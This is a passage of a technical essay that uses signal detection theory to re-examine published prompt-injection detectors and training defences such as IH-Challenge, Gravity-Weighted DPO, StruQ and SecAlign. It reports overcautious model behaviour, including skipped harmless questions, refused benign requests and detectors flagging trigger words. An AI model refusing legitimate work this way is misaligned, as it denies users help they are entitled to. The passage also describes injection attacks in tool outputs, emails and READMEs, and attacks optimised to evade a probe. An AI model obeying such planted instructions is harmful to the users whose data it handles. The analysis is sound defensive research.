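| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

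PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every text, came first on BIPIA and near the bottom on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests. It had been trained on similar tool outputs containing planted instructions, though Liu found none of the tests' own attacks in the training data that could be checked. False-alarm rates carried over much better between the two agent tests, so a developer can learn a lot by running a detector on harmless outputs alone.

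These results don't show whether newer detectors meet the 0.1% standard. The comparison used only 585 harmless outputs from AgentDojo, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.17%. Horizon-Labs flagged none of a separate set of 339 clean outputs, but that is good evidence only that its false alarm rate is below about 0.9%.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* trained several detectors on about 700 prompts, tested them on unfamiliar ones, and found that the choice of threshold can change which one does best. On a test whose harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks, a simple model based on word frequencies had a higher average F1 than DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model (0.81 against 0.73). With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, DeBERTa caught more attacks than the simpler model (35% against 23%). LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, caught none at that false-alarm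 rate, although on a more conventional test it had the highest hit rate of the detectors compared.

Some of this instability comes from small samples. The familiar test set had 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms. The study attributes much of the rest to poor calibration, meaning that the scores don't match the true probabilities of an attack. Poor calibration can make a threshold chosen on one dataset fail on another. But it can't explain a low hit rate at 1% false alarms on the test set's own ROC curve, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores, and rescaling them doesn't change that order.

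Shire and Kim found a case where no threshold works. Their best detector had an area under the curve of 0.998 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. They tried every threshold that kept F1 on the ordinary data at 0.95 or more, and the lowest false-alarm rate on those prompts averaged 23%. In one run, about a third of their full set of difficult harmless prompts scored above 0.9, in the same range as real attacks, so only a detector that was better at recognizing attacks could separate the two.

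In *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests long documents such as papers and résumés, two of nine detectors flagged every harmless document and two others missed every attack. One cause of false alarms, described in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), is that many detectors split a document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window scores too high. If the windows are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. Such a detector can still rank documents well. In the same study, the area under the curve stayed at 0.998 for 2,000-word documents, while the false-alarm rate at the default threshold rose with length.

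### Better recognition or just a higher threshold?

Kale and Vishwanath's experiment shows how the ROC curve can separate these two explanations. They studied linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Testers usually take the harmless cases from other moments in attacked conversations, so a probe can do well by recognising when attacks tend to arrive. To prevent this, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They then added clean twins and harmless texts formatted like attacks to the training data and kept the classifier the same.

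In applications that the probes had seen in training, the median false-alarm rate on clean twins across six models fell from 59% to 17% at the default threshold. The hit rate for plain-text attacks barely changed, from 97% to 96%. The area under the ROC curve for formatted attacks against their twins rose from 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes had become better at recognising attacks.

In new applications, false alarms fell from 39% to 6%, but the hit rate for plain-text attacks also fell, from 89% to 58%, and the area under the curve for formatted attacks rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. Much of this change came from the probes flagging fewer inputs overall, even if they also became somewhat better at ranking plain-text attacks.

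### What should count as the signal?

The tests of text detectors described so far mostly count a hit when the detector flags a text containing an injection. But models resist many injections without help. If the detector blocks a text that the model would have handled correctly, the user loses an email or a page, and the block prevents no hijack.

In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to classify the sentiment of 500 texts with planted instructions, using six prompt templates. The model resisted 322 of the attacks with the plainest template, 235 with another weak template, and all 500 with the two strongest, which repeat the task and add an explicit safety rule. The existing detectors in the comparison still rejected between 86% and 100% of the attacks that the model would have resisted.

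BASIS uses two probes that measure how the model divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside text, before the model writes anything. The first estimates whether the text contains an injection. The second, trained only on attacks, estimates whether the model will obey the injection. The system rejects a text only if both scores exceed their thresholds. In the sentiment test, BASIS rejected at most 12.4% of the attacks that the model would have resisted, and at most 3.8% of all attacks got past BASIS and hijacked the model.

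How good a detector looks can depend heavily on how the signal is defined. With the plainest template, the first probe alone flagged all 178 successful attacks and all 322 failed ones. If the signal is "an injection is present", this result is excellent, and the probe's area is 1.000. If the signal is "the model would be hijacked", the same probe has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100% among the attacks, so its alarms don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The two probes together caught about 170 of the successful attacks and wrongly rejected 12.4% of the failed ones, for a d′ of about 2.85.

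The new definition also lowers the base rate. About eight pages per million contain an injection, but Khodayari and colleagues' tests suggest that a model would obey the injection on only about one page in 8 million. If PromptShield caught these injections as often as others, only about 1 in 12,000 of its alarms at the 0.1% setting would prevent a hijack.

By the same arithmetic, the over-refusal that BASIS reduces is a small problem on the open web. Rejecting every failed attack would block at most eight pages per million, compared with about 1,000 harmless pages at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Over-refusal matters much more where injections are common in text the user needs, such as a job board that adds one to every listing.

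Detectors may also do worst on the attacks that succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods that read a model's internal state. On one Qwen model, PIShield, which learns to recognise that an injection is present, and Attention Tracker, which measures attention shifting away from the user's task, had almost the same area overall (0.793 and 0.794). PIShield's area was 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones, while Attention Tracker's was 0.949 and 0.691. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy both for a detector to spot and for the model to reject. If so, a detector's hit rate over all attacks overstates how much protection it adds to the model behind it. They had adapted the methods and deliberately added successful attacks to the test, so the size of the gap may not apply elsewhere, but a second model showed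 the same pattern.

Defining the signal as a hijack has drawbacks too. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the model and the prompt, so the developer has to relabel the attacks and recheck the detector after each update. d′ also becomes harder to compare between versions, because a more resistant model leaves only the most effective attacks in the signal. Letting a known injection through is also risky, because it relies on the second probe. When Qin and colleagues optimised attacks to evade that probe, the share that passed BASIS and hijacked the model rose from 0.6% to 24%, in a test of 50 attacks.

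A developer could use one score to warn the user whenever an injection is probably present, and the other to block the text only when the model is likely to obey the injection. The user would then still learn of attempts that the model resists.

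## Training experiments that report both kinds of error

Unlike a detector, a trained model usually has one operating point before training and another after, so an outsider can only compare the two. Many studies publish only the hit rate. A few also publish the false-alarm rate, which allows a rough calculation of d′ and c. In one case, the results contradict part of the study's conclusions.

### How IH-Challenge trains a model

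Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built IH-Challenge, a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses to a task and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Each task has a message from a trusted source, such as a system message requiring every answer to be valid JSON, and an empty slot for a message from a less trusted source. A short Python program grades the response only on whether it follows the trusted instruction, so the grade stays valid whatever an attacker puts in the slot.

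The team graded the answers with code because language models judge these conflicts unreliably. In one example, the system message asked for a sentiment label in lower case and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but a judge model scored the attack as successful. The team also kept the tasks easy, so that a failure would indicate trouble with the conflict rather than the task.

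During training, a second language model with no safety guardrails writes the attacks. It proposes a message, is told whether the current version of the model being trained broke the rule, and revises the message until it runs out of tries. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

A model could do well on many of these tasks just by refusing. If the training set has no legitimate cases, the earlier threshold formula gives a β of zero, and the best behaviour is to resist everything. Guo and colleagues mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, which a model that always refused would fail. They also added a family of tasks in which refusing counts as failure. One kind, described earlier, uses a password that the system message says is not confidential. In another, the attacker takes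 a harmless request, such as one for a dummy four-digit PIN for testing, and rewrites it to sound forbidden. The attacker is told to find wording that a cautious model will get wrong but a reckless one will get right, so it searches for false alarms as well as misses.

### What the cases where refusing fails add

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on all four task families, then repeated the training with some families left out. They report robustness (the share of attacks the model resists) and an over-refusal score (the share of harmless cases it handles correctly). The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the over-refusal score.

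| Training tasks | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-5-Mini) | 84.1% | 15.0% | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Several rules at once, and strict output formats | 92.4% | 10.1% | 2.71 | −0.08 |
| The same, plus single rules | 95.7% | 16.9% | 2.68 | −0.38 |
| All of these, plus cases where refusing fails | 94.1% | 5.0% | 3.21 | 0.04 |

Adding the single-rule tasks to the harder ones lowered c by 0.30 and left d′ almost unchanged, so the effect was almost entirely a change of threshold. This is probably because a refusal satisfies many single rules, such as keeping a PIN secret or not swearing, but rarely satisfies six rules at once when some of them require a particular word or format.

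Adding the cases where refusing fails cut false alarms from 16.9% to 5.0% and lowered the hit rate by only 1.6 points, to 94.1%. If only the threshold had moved, the hit rate would have fallen to about 85% at that false-alarm rate. Unequal distributions probably don't explain the difference, because a single curve through both points would need a slope of about 0.22 on z axes, well below the range Swets found. A developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen the version without these cases. When half of all inputs are attacks, that version is better only if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. At eight attacks per million inputs, a miss would have to be more than about 930,000 times as bad.

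The fully trained model scored 1.00 on an over-refusal test drawn from much the same distribution as the training tasks and 0.90 on one adapted from another source, TensorTrust. The mean of the two matches its over-refusal score of 0.950. The version without the fourth family averages 0.831, with no breakdown by test. If it also scored 0.90 on TensorTrust, it scored about 0.76 on the other test, and the entire difference in false alarms comes from cases that resemble the training tasks.

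Another result suggests that the extra suspicion did spread further, to conversations unlike the training tasks. On safety-sensitive conversations typical of ChatGPT, leaving out the fourth family raised the safety score from 0.957 to 0.974 but lowered the helpfulness score from 0.773 to 0.613. The helpfulness score isn't the share of legitimate requests that the model fulfilled, so it can't be converted into a false-alarm rate, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

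### The gain on attacks from outside the training set

TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players attack and defend access codes. It was not part of the training, though some IH-Challenge tasks resemble it. Its over-refusal version changes the trusted instruction so that it no longer conflicts with the request. GPT-5-Mini's score on these harmless cases fell from 0.91 to 0.90. Its robustness rose from 0.86 to 0.94 against attacks on a system message and from 0.76 to 0.91 against attacks on a developer message.

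In the first setting d′ rises from 2.42 to 2.84, and in the second from 2.05 to 2.62. The criterion c falls by about 0.27 and 0.35, mainly because better recognition moves the midpoint between the distributions, as in the theoretical example. If training had only lowered the threshold, the over-refusal score would have dropped to about 0.81 in the first setting and 0.76 in the second. These results are better evidence of improved recognition than the ablation because the harmless cases did not come from the training distribution, but they are limited by fixed attacks and scores with only two decimal places.

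Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks and revise their attempts as they went. Those who succeeded against a given combination of model and task type split a bounty, usually $510, which gave them a reason to persist with the hard combinations and keep their methods to themselves.

| Model | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
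|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After IH-Challenge training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

This comes close to the fair comparison described in the theory, because people wrote fresh attacks against each version. At any fixed false-alarm rate, the fall from 36.2% to 11.7% raises d′ by about 0.84. On harmless tasks of the same kind, the over-refusal score rose from 0.79 to 1.00, which means fewer false alarms. Both errors therefore fell, and a lower threshold can't reduce both. But those harmless tasks resembled the training, and nobody asked the 127 people to look for false alarms. A persistent attacker can still make progress. When the team trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate climbed throughout its training.

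Resistance to injections hidden in tool outputs rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on an internal test and from 0.88 to 0.91 on a public one, CyberSecEval 2, but neither result includes a false-alarm rate for legitimate text in tool outputs.

The model became slightly worse in ordinary use. On a private set of questions representative of ChatGPT conversations, its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score designed to reflect users' preferences about style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which announced the dataset, lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions", though science and mathematics scores held steady. Over-refusal tests don't measure these declines, which may have nothing to do with refusal. But the declines affect people who never encounter an attack, and that is nearly all users.

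### Gravity-Weighted DPO

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used harmless cases that match their attacks more closely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a hierarchy of five levels, which from the top are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Their test has 458 conflicts between levels and 994 harmless controls. They made each control by replacing only the attacking text in a conflict with compatible text, so a model that refuses any prompt that has the form of a conflict will refuse the controls too.

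Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer obeys the higher level and the rejected one obeys the lower level. For each pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(λΔ − δ)

Δ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ is a scaling constant (Bolliger and Jäger write it as β, which already has another meaning here). In standard DPO, δ is zero. A positive δ sets a margin, so the loss stays high until the preferred answer is clearly ahead.

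Gravity-Weighted DPO makes the margin depend on how serious the violation is. The linear version multiplies 0.3 by the number of levels between the two instructions. The bilateral version multiplies that result by the number of levels below the higher instruction. A tool output that overrides a platform rule gets a margin of 1.2 under the linear version and 4.8 under the bilateral one. For a tool output that overrides the user, as in Bob's email, both versions give the smallest margin, 0.3.

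Using larger margins only for conflicts between instructions could simply make the model more cautious. The researchers therefore included about 2,000 training pairs, with no margin, in which the lower-level instruction is harmless and the model should obey it.

### Did the bilateral version improve on both errors?

Bolliger and Jäger conclude that the bilateral version is a Pareto improvement on both standard DPO and the linear version, meaning that it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. The table shows their main results with d′ and c added.

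| Training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 12.0% | 2.07 | 0.14 |
| Linear margin | 71.9% | 2.4% | 2.56 | 0.70 |
| Bilateral margin | 83.8% | 5.7% | 2.57 | 0.30 |
| Linear margin, trained on three levels | 77.8% | 7.4% | 2.21 | 0.34 |
| Linear margin, no role embeddings | 67.7% | 57.6% | 0.27 | −0.33 |

The claim holds against standard DPO, since the bilateral version resists more attacks and raises fewer false alarms. It fails against the linear version. The bilateral version's rate of resisting attacks is 12 percentage points higher than the linear version's, but it raises more than twice as many false alarms, and the two d′ values are within 0.01 of each other. On these figures, the two versions look like one model at two thresholds, since a single curve with a slope of about 1 passes through both points.

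Which version is better depends on how common attacks are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Moving from the linear version to the bilateral one raises the hit rate by 3.6 percentage points for each point it adds to the false alarm rate. If one case in ten is an attack, the move is worthwhile when a miss is at least 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If eight cases per million are attacks, a miss has to be about 35,000 times as bad.

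The scoring rules complicate the results. Bolliger and Jäger count a hit only if the model both obeys the higher instruction and does not follow the lower one, so an assistant that refuses to open Bob's email scores a miss. They count a false alarm only if the model refuses outright, so a model that skips a harmless instruction without saying so does not raise one.

As resisting is defined here, a model scores a hit whenever it doesn't act on the attack. In the published results, the linear model followed the lower instruction in 7.9% of conflicts and the bilateral model in 10.9%. This gives hit rates of 92.1% and 89.1%, and d′ values of 3.39 and 2.81. The linear model makes fewer errors of both kinds. But in 21% of conflicts it neither followed the attack nor obeyed the higher instruction, compared with 5.5% for the bilateral model. The bilateral model's advantage may therefore be that it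 finishes the right task more often, rather than that it recognises more attacks.

Across the three five-level versions, the margins grow from standard DPO to linear to bilateral, but false alarms fall from 12.0% to 2.4% and then rise to 5.7%, and hits also fall and then rise. If margins had a steady effect on caution, the linear version should lie between the other two. Bolliger and Jäger describe the linear margin as a regulariser, something that restrains what the model learns, and credit the bilateral margin with recovering the lost hits. They could be right, but they trained each version only once, and another random seed might have given a different order.

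If the test cases are independent, sampling error makes the difference in d′ between linear and bilateral uncertain by roughly 0.3 either way. The gap of 0.5 between bilateral and standard DPO is well outside that range. The 0.3 estimate doesn't include variation between training runs, which can't be measured from one seed.

### Do role embeddings only set the threshold?

All but the last model in the table use Instructional Segment Embeddings (ISE), which *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. ISE adds a second learned list that depends on the token's source. Every word of Bob's email is then marked as data, and every word of the user's request gets a different mark. The usual method puts special markers only at the start and end of each message. Wu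 and colleagues argue that this signal fades in long texts and that attackers can imitate the markers.

When Bolliger and Jäger removed ISE from the linear version, the hit rate fell from 71.9% to 67.7%, and false alarms rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They conclude that ISE mainly calibrates the refusal threshold and contributes little to resolving conflicts. But a lower threshold alone should have raised the hit rate. If the model had kept the d′ of 2.56 it had with ISE, then at a false alarm rate of 57.6% it should have resisted 99.7% of attacks, rather than 67.7%.

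Instead, d′ fell to about 0.3, so the model could barely tell conflicts from their benign controls. A shift along a single curve can't explain this result, because hits went down while false alarms went up. The claim also fails under the more generous count of hits, where d′ falls from 3.39 to 1.35 even though the hit rate rises slightly, from 92.1% to 93.9%.

The researchers' explanation also fits a loss of recognition. They suggest that without ISE, the model detects that a piece of text is marked off but can't identify its level, so it refuses anything with that structure.

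Their interpretation fits the results better on XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe user requests with no conflict between levels. The model without ISE refused all of the unsafe requests and 73.5% of the safe ones, while the linear version refused 97.0% and 46.5%. With the log-linear correction, removing ISE raises d′ from about 1.9 to 2.2 and lowers c from −0.9 to −1.7, so for harmful requests it mostly changed the refusal threshold. The model seems to have kept its original ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but it lost the ability to use the source of an instruction.

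Tests made up only of attacks give the opposite ranking. The model without ISE resisted 96.9% of TensorTrust attacks, more than any other version, and standard DPO came second with 90.6%. The SEP test puts a stray question into the data and checks whether the model answers it. It also measures how many responses are substantive, which guards against a misleading ranking. The model without ISE answered the stray question in 4.7% of its substantive responses, but fewer than half of its responses were substantive. The bilateral version answered it in 11.8% of its substantive responses, and 98.3% of its responses were substantive.

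Wu and colleagues trained models with and without ISE and saw no such collapse, so Bolliger and Jäger's experiment doesn't show that models generally need ISE. The collapse in that experiment may have come from their particular training method or from one unlucky run. For a model that Wu and colleagues trained on ordinary data, ISE raised average resistance to familiar injections from 50.2% to 74.6%. It also raised the share of harmless chat requests the model answered, out of 691, by about ten percentage points. Both errors fell, which suggests that the model became better at recognizing injections, although the harmless requests contained no instructions from third parties. For the two other models Wu and colleagues tested, ISE raised resistance but slightly lowered the share of harmless requests answered, so part of the gain could be caution.

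Wu and colleagues also report hits that did not come from recognising an attack. Their model that best kept its system message secret was trained on the ordinary data, and it did well partly because it followed instructions poorly. When an attacker persuaded it to reveal the message, it sometimes produced only part of the text, which the test counted as a successful defence.

The averages also hide differences between pairs of levels. The bilateral model's hit rate ranges from 64% to 98% across the ten pairs, and mixing pairs with different thresholds lowers the combined d′. Bolliger and Jäger don't give false-alarm rates for each pair, so readers can't correct for this. For a user's message against a tool output, the pair closest to Bob's email, the model trained on three levels had the highest hit rate, 88.7%, compared with 73.6% for the bilateral version. Its d′ on that pair could be higher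 or lower than its overall d′. All these values of d′ also assume that the two distributions are equally wide, which nobody can check with only one operating point per model.

### Training a model to reason about conflicts

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to think about how the user's request relates to the system message before answering. They started from 7,192 instruction-following tasks that code can grade. In half of them, another language model rewrote the user's request to conflict with the system message. For example, if the system message asked for at least eight highlighted sections, the rewritten request asked for no special formatting. The other half had no conflict. *HIPO* (2026) uses the same one-to-one mix, with the stated purpose of keeping the model from becoming too conservative.

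The table compares each model's TensorTrust results before and after this training, with the same system prompts both times. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model failed to help with.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 53.2% | 14.0% → 13.4% | 0.96 → 1.19 | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9% → 67.4% | 13.2% → 13.2% | 1.14 → 1.57 | 0.55 → 0.33 |
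| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% → 63.4% | 12.6% → 13.2% | 1.14 → 1.46 | 0.58 → 0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 88.2% → 93.2% | 19.0% → 20.1% | 2.07 → 2.33 | −0.15 → −0.33 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 60.5% → 42.1% | 66.7% → 28.3% | −0.17 → 0.37 | −0.35 → 0.39 |

For Qwen3-8B, hits rose by 16.5 points while the false-alarm rate did not change, so on this test the model got better at telling attacks from legitimate requests. The other four models' d′ also rose. Guo and colleagues criticise this dataset as more prone to over-refusal than their own. They may be right, but on TensorTrust the training hardly increased false alarms in any of the five models.

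The results for Phi-4-mini-reasoning show how misleading attack figures can be. The model resisted *fewer* attacks after training, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the tradeoff between rejecting too much and too little. But before training, it failed two-thirds of the legitimate requests and was slightly more likely to fail one of those than to resist an attack. Training made it more compliant and a little better at telling legitimate requests from attacks. Many of its early failures probably came from a lack of ability, since its makers had trained it mostly for mathematics.

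The results for jailbreaks are weaker. On a test called WildJailbreak, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B resisted 76.1% of harmful requests after training, up from 61.9%, but it also refused 3.6% of harmless ones, up from 1.2%. Its d′ fell from 2.56 to 2.51, so a greater tendency to refuse accounts for the whole gain. Zheng and colleagues call such falls in helpfulness minor, and tripling a small refusal rate may well be tolerable. The harmless scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 prompts, so refusals rose from about three to nine.

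Qwen3-8B trained without reasoning had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than the version trained with reasoning (27.6% against 41.3%), but it refused far more harmless requests (22.4% against 2.4%). Its d′ was also lower (1.35 against 2.20), so a developer who looked only at attack success would have picked the worse model.

### When every training example contains an attack

A training set can penalise refusal even if every example contains an attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used DPO on tasks with an injected instruction in the data. The preferred answer was the one the model gave before this training to the same task without the injection. Refusing is never the preferred answer, because every example still has a user task to complete.

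This alone did not prevent false alarms. One version of the training always put the injection at the end of the data. The resulting Llama 3.3 70B never obeyed an injection in AgentDojo, a simulated office environment, but it completed only 15.5% of the user's tasks. It had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. When training put about half of the injections at the beginning, the model completed 84.5% of tasks and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. Before any defensive training, it completed 59.8% of tasks and attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time.

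The trained model did better than the untrained model on both outcomes, which again suggests better recognition. But task completion is a poor substitute for a false-alarm rate. The untrained model failed 40% of its tasks with no attack present, and few of those failures can have been false alarms, because it had not been trained to resist injections. Some of the rise in task completion to 84.5% must therefore come from better use of tools. Both results were worse when GPT-5 wrote the preferred answers instead of the model itself. The trained model then completed 57.7% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time.

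This experiment also shows that a model can learn to separate sources without ISE. The team put outside text in its own marked message type, without role embeddings, and the model kept nearly all its usefulness on the other benchmarks.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained on 9,544 examples in which two messages each ask the model to process the other. For example, the system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right answer puts the user's message in tags without obeying it. Code generates both the right and the wrong answer.

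They measure conflict resistance by dividing performance with a conflict present by performance on the same task without one. This ratio penalises a model that refuses only when it sees a conflict, and a model that refuses everything gains nothing. Training raised the ratio by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. Average scores on eight sets of conflict-free tasks rose 1.7 points for Qwen and fell 1.1 points for Gemma. The ratio can't be converted to d′, but a mere rise in suspicion would not produce a large gain under conflict with almost no loss elsewhere.

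After the team combined these examples with an existing conflict dataset, the ratio exceeded 100% in a few categories, meaning the model did its task better with an attack present than without one. The team calls this over-defence and takes it as a sign that training on conflicts alone is not enough. They leave mixing in conflict-free examples to later work.

Their examples teach the model to treat lower-priority text as material to be processed. This is the right way to handle Bob's order to forward the inbox. In one of their tests, a user asked for an analysis of a software project whose README contained an instruction to run an installation command. The untrained model tried to run the command, while the trained one summarised the project and asked first. If the user had asked the model to install the project instead, the same habit could have stopped it from following the README at all.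 If a model quietly skipped a legitimate step like this, none of the false-alarm rates in these experiments would reflect it.

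## Diagnostic experiments: false alarms caused by surface features

A false-alarm rate covers only the kinds of legitimate input the tester thought to include. Diagnostic experiments are designed to find the kinds the tester missed. The experimenter takes harmless inputs, gives them one surface feature common in attacks, such as a typical word or a position near the end of the prompt, and checks whether the model resists them more often. None of these inputs contains an attack, so each one the model resists is a false alarm.

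### Trigger words

Many of these tests derive from NotInject, the set of harmless texts published with *InjecGuard*. To build it, *InjecGuard* first identified words that ranked much higher in attacks than in ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words with no real link to attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences using these trigger words, a third with one, a third with two and a third with three, and people checked the results.

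The table uses the team's figures for four detectors to calculate d′ twice, with the same attacks but different harmless texts.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarms, ordinary texts | False alarms, NotInject | d′, ordinary texts | d′, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% | 1.28 | −0.48 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% | 1.41 | 1.24 |
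| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 1.82 | 1.89 |

PromptGuard's d′ on NotInject is negative because it flagged harmless texts with trigger words more often than it flagged real attacks. ProtectAIv2 separated attacks from ordinary texts to some extent, but barely separated attacks from NotInject texts.

InjecGuard had the same weakness at first. Adding 435 synthetic attacks in unusual formats to its training data raised its hit rate from 70.2% to 76.0%, but also raised its false-alarm rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%, and d′ fell from 1.21 to 1.07. The team then fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. After the team added 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained from scratch, false alarms dropped to 12.7% and hits rose slightly, to 77.4%. The detector was now better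 at telling attacks from harmless text on this test, although GPT-4o-mini wrote the new training texts in much the same way as it had written NotInject.

### How StruQ and SecAlign train a model

Detectors only classify text. To find out whether models trained to resist hijacking have similar weaknesses, researchers have mostly tested two published methods.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses reserved markers to separate the trusted instruction from the outside data. A filter removes those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The team fine-tuned models on ordinary instruction-following examples and left half of them unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, the team added an instruction from another example to the end of the data, sometimes after a fake answer to the original task. The target output was always the answer to the trusted instruction.

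*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) used DPO, the training on pairs of answers described in the previous section. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the task (check whether a number is prime) and then asks whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Every training example contains an injection at the end of the data.

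Neither StruQ nor SecAlign trains the model to refuse, and on their developers' tests both seem to leave its usefulness almost unchanged. StruQ cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to 2% or less and changed a general usefulness score by about one point at most. SecAlign did not lower the usefulness score, and it did better than StruQ against computer-optimised attacks. The strongest of these succeeded 8% of the time against a SecAlign version of Llama 3 8B and 45% of the time against a StruQ version.

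### Two harmless questions in one prompt

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 and Mistral for position, trigger-word and topic biases. To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. The table gives the share of questions that each model left unanswered on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

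| Model | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

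When a prompt contained two MMLU questions, Llama trained with StruQ left 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones unanswered. The researchers paired the questions at random, so the second ones were no harder. The undefended Llama left only 4% of second questions unanswered, but this comparison is less reliable because, by Li and colleagues' description, the undefended models saw each question in a separate prompt. It therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effect of pairing the questions. A follow-up with five questions per prompt also suggests that pairing alone does not explain the unanswered questions. The undefended Mistral answered at a steady rate throughout, while the response rate of its StruQ version fell sharply from the second question on.

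Li and colleagues counted as a refusal any response from which they could not extract an answer, including empty or badly formatted ones. The undefended Mistral "refused" 24% of first GPQA questions, though it had no training against hijacking that could explain this. A skipped question is still a false alarm as defined here, because the model did not act on a legitimate instruction. But the figures don't show that the model was suspicious of the instruction.

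The layout of the Llama prompts also makes the results harder to interpret. The first question was in the user's message and the second was in a separate message labelled "input", which Chen and colleagues use for untrusted data in Meta-SecAlign, the later version of SecAlign. The system message asked for both answers, so the model should have given them, but the label may have affected its response as well as the second question's position. Chen and colleagues also warn that SecAlign models may do unpredictably worse if the prompt format differs from the one used in training. However, the label can't explain the whole effect, because the SecAlign version of Mistral still skipped about 90% of second MMLU questions when both questions were in the same message.

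### What the trigger-word and topic results support

To test whether trigger words cause false alarms, Li and colleagues ran external detectors on about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and on the 113 NotInject texts that contain three trigger words. They then removed the trigger words from those texts and ran the detectors again. The table gives the false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words removed |
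|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40–50% in both trained models and external detectors. The texts contain three trigger words, and only ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard show rises that large (40 and 49 points). Among the trained models, the largest rise was 16 points, for the SecAlign version of Llama, and the undefended Llama also rose by 5. The SecAlign version of Mistral flagged none of the 113 texts. The researchers asked these models only to judge whether each text was an injection, which is weak evidence of whether they would carry out the request.

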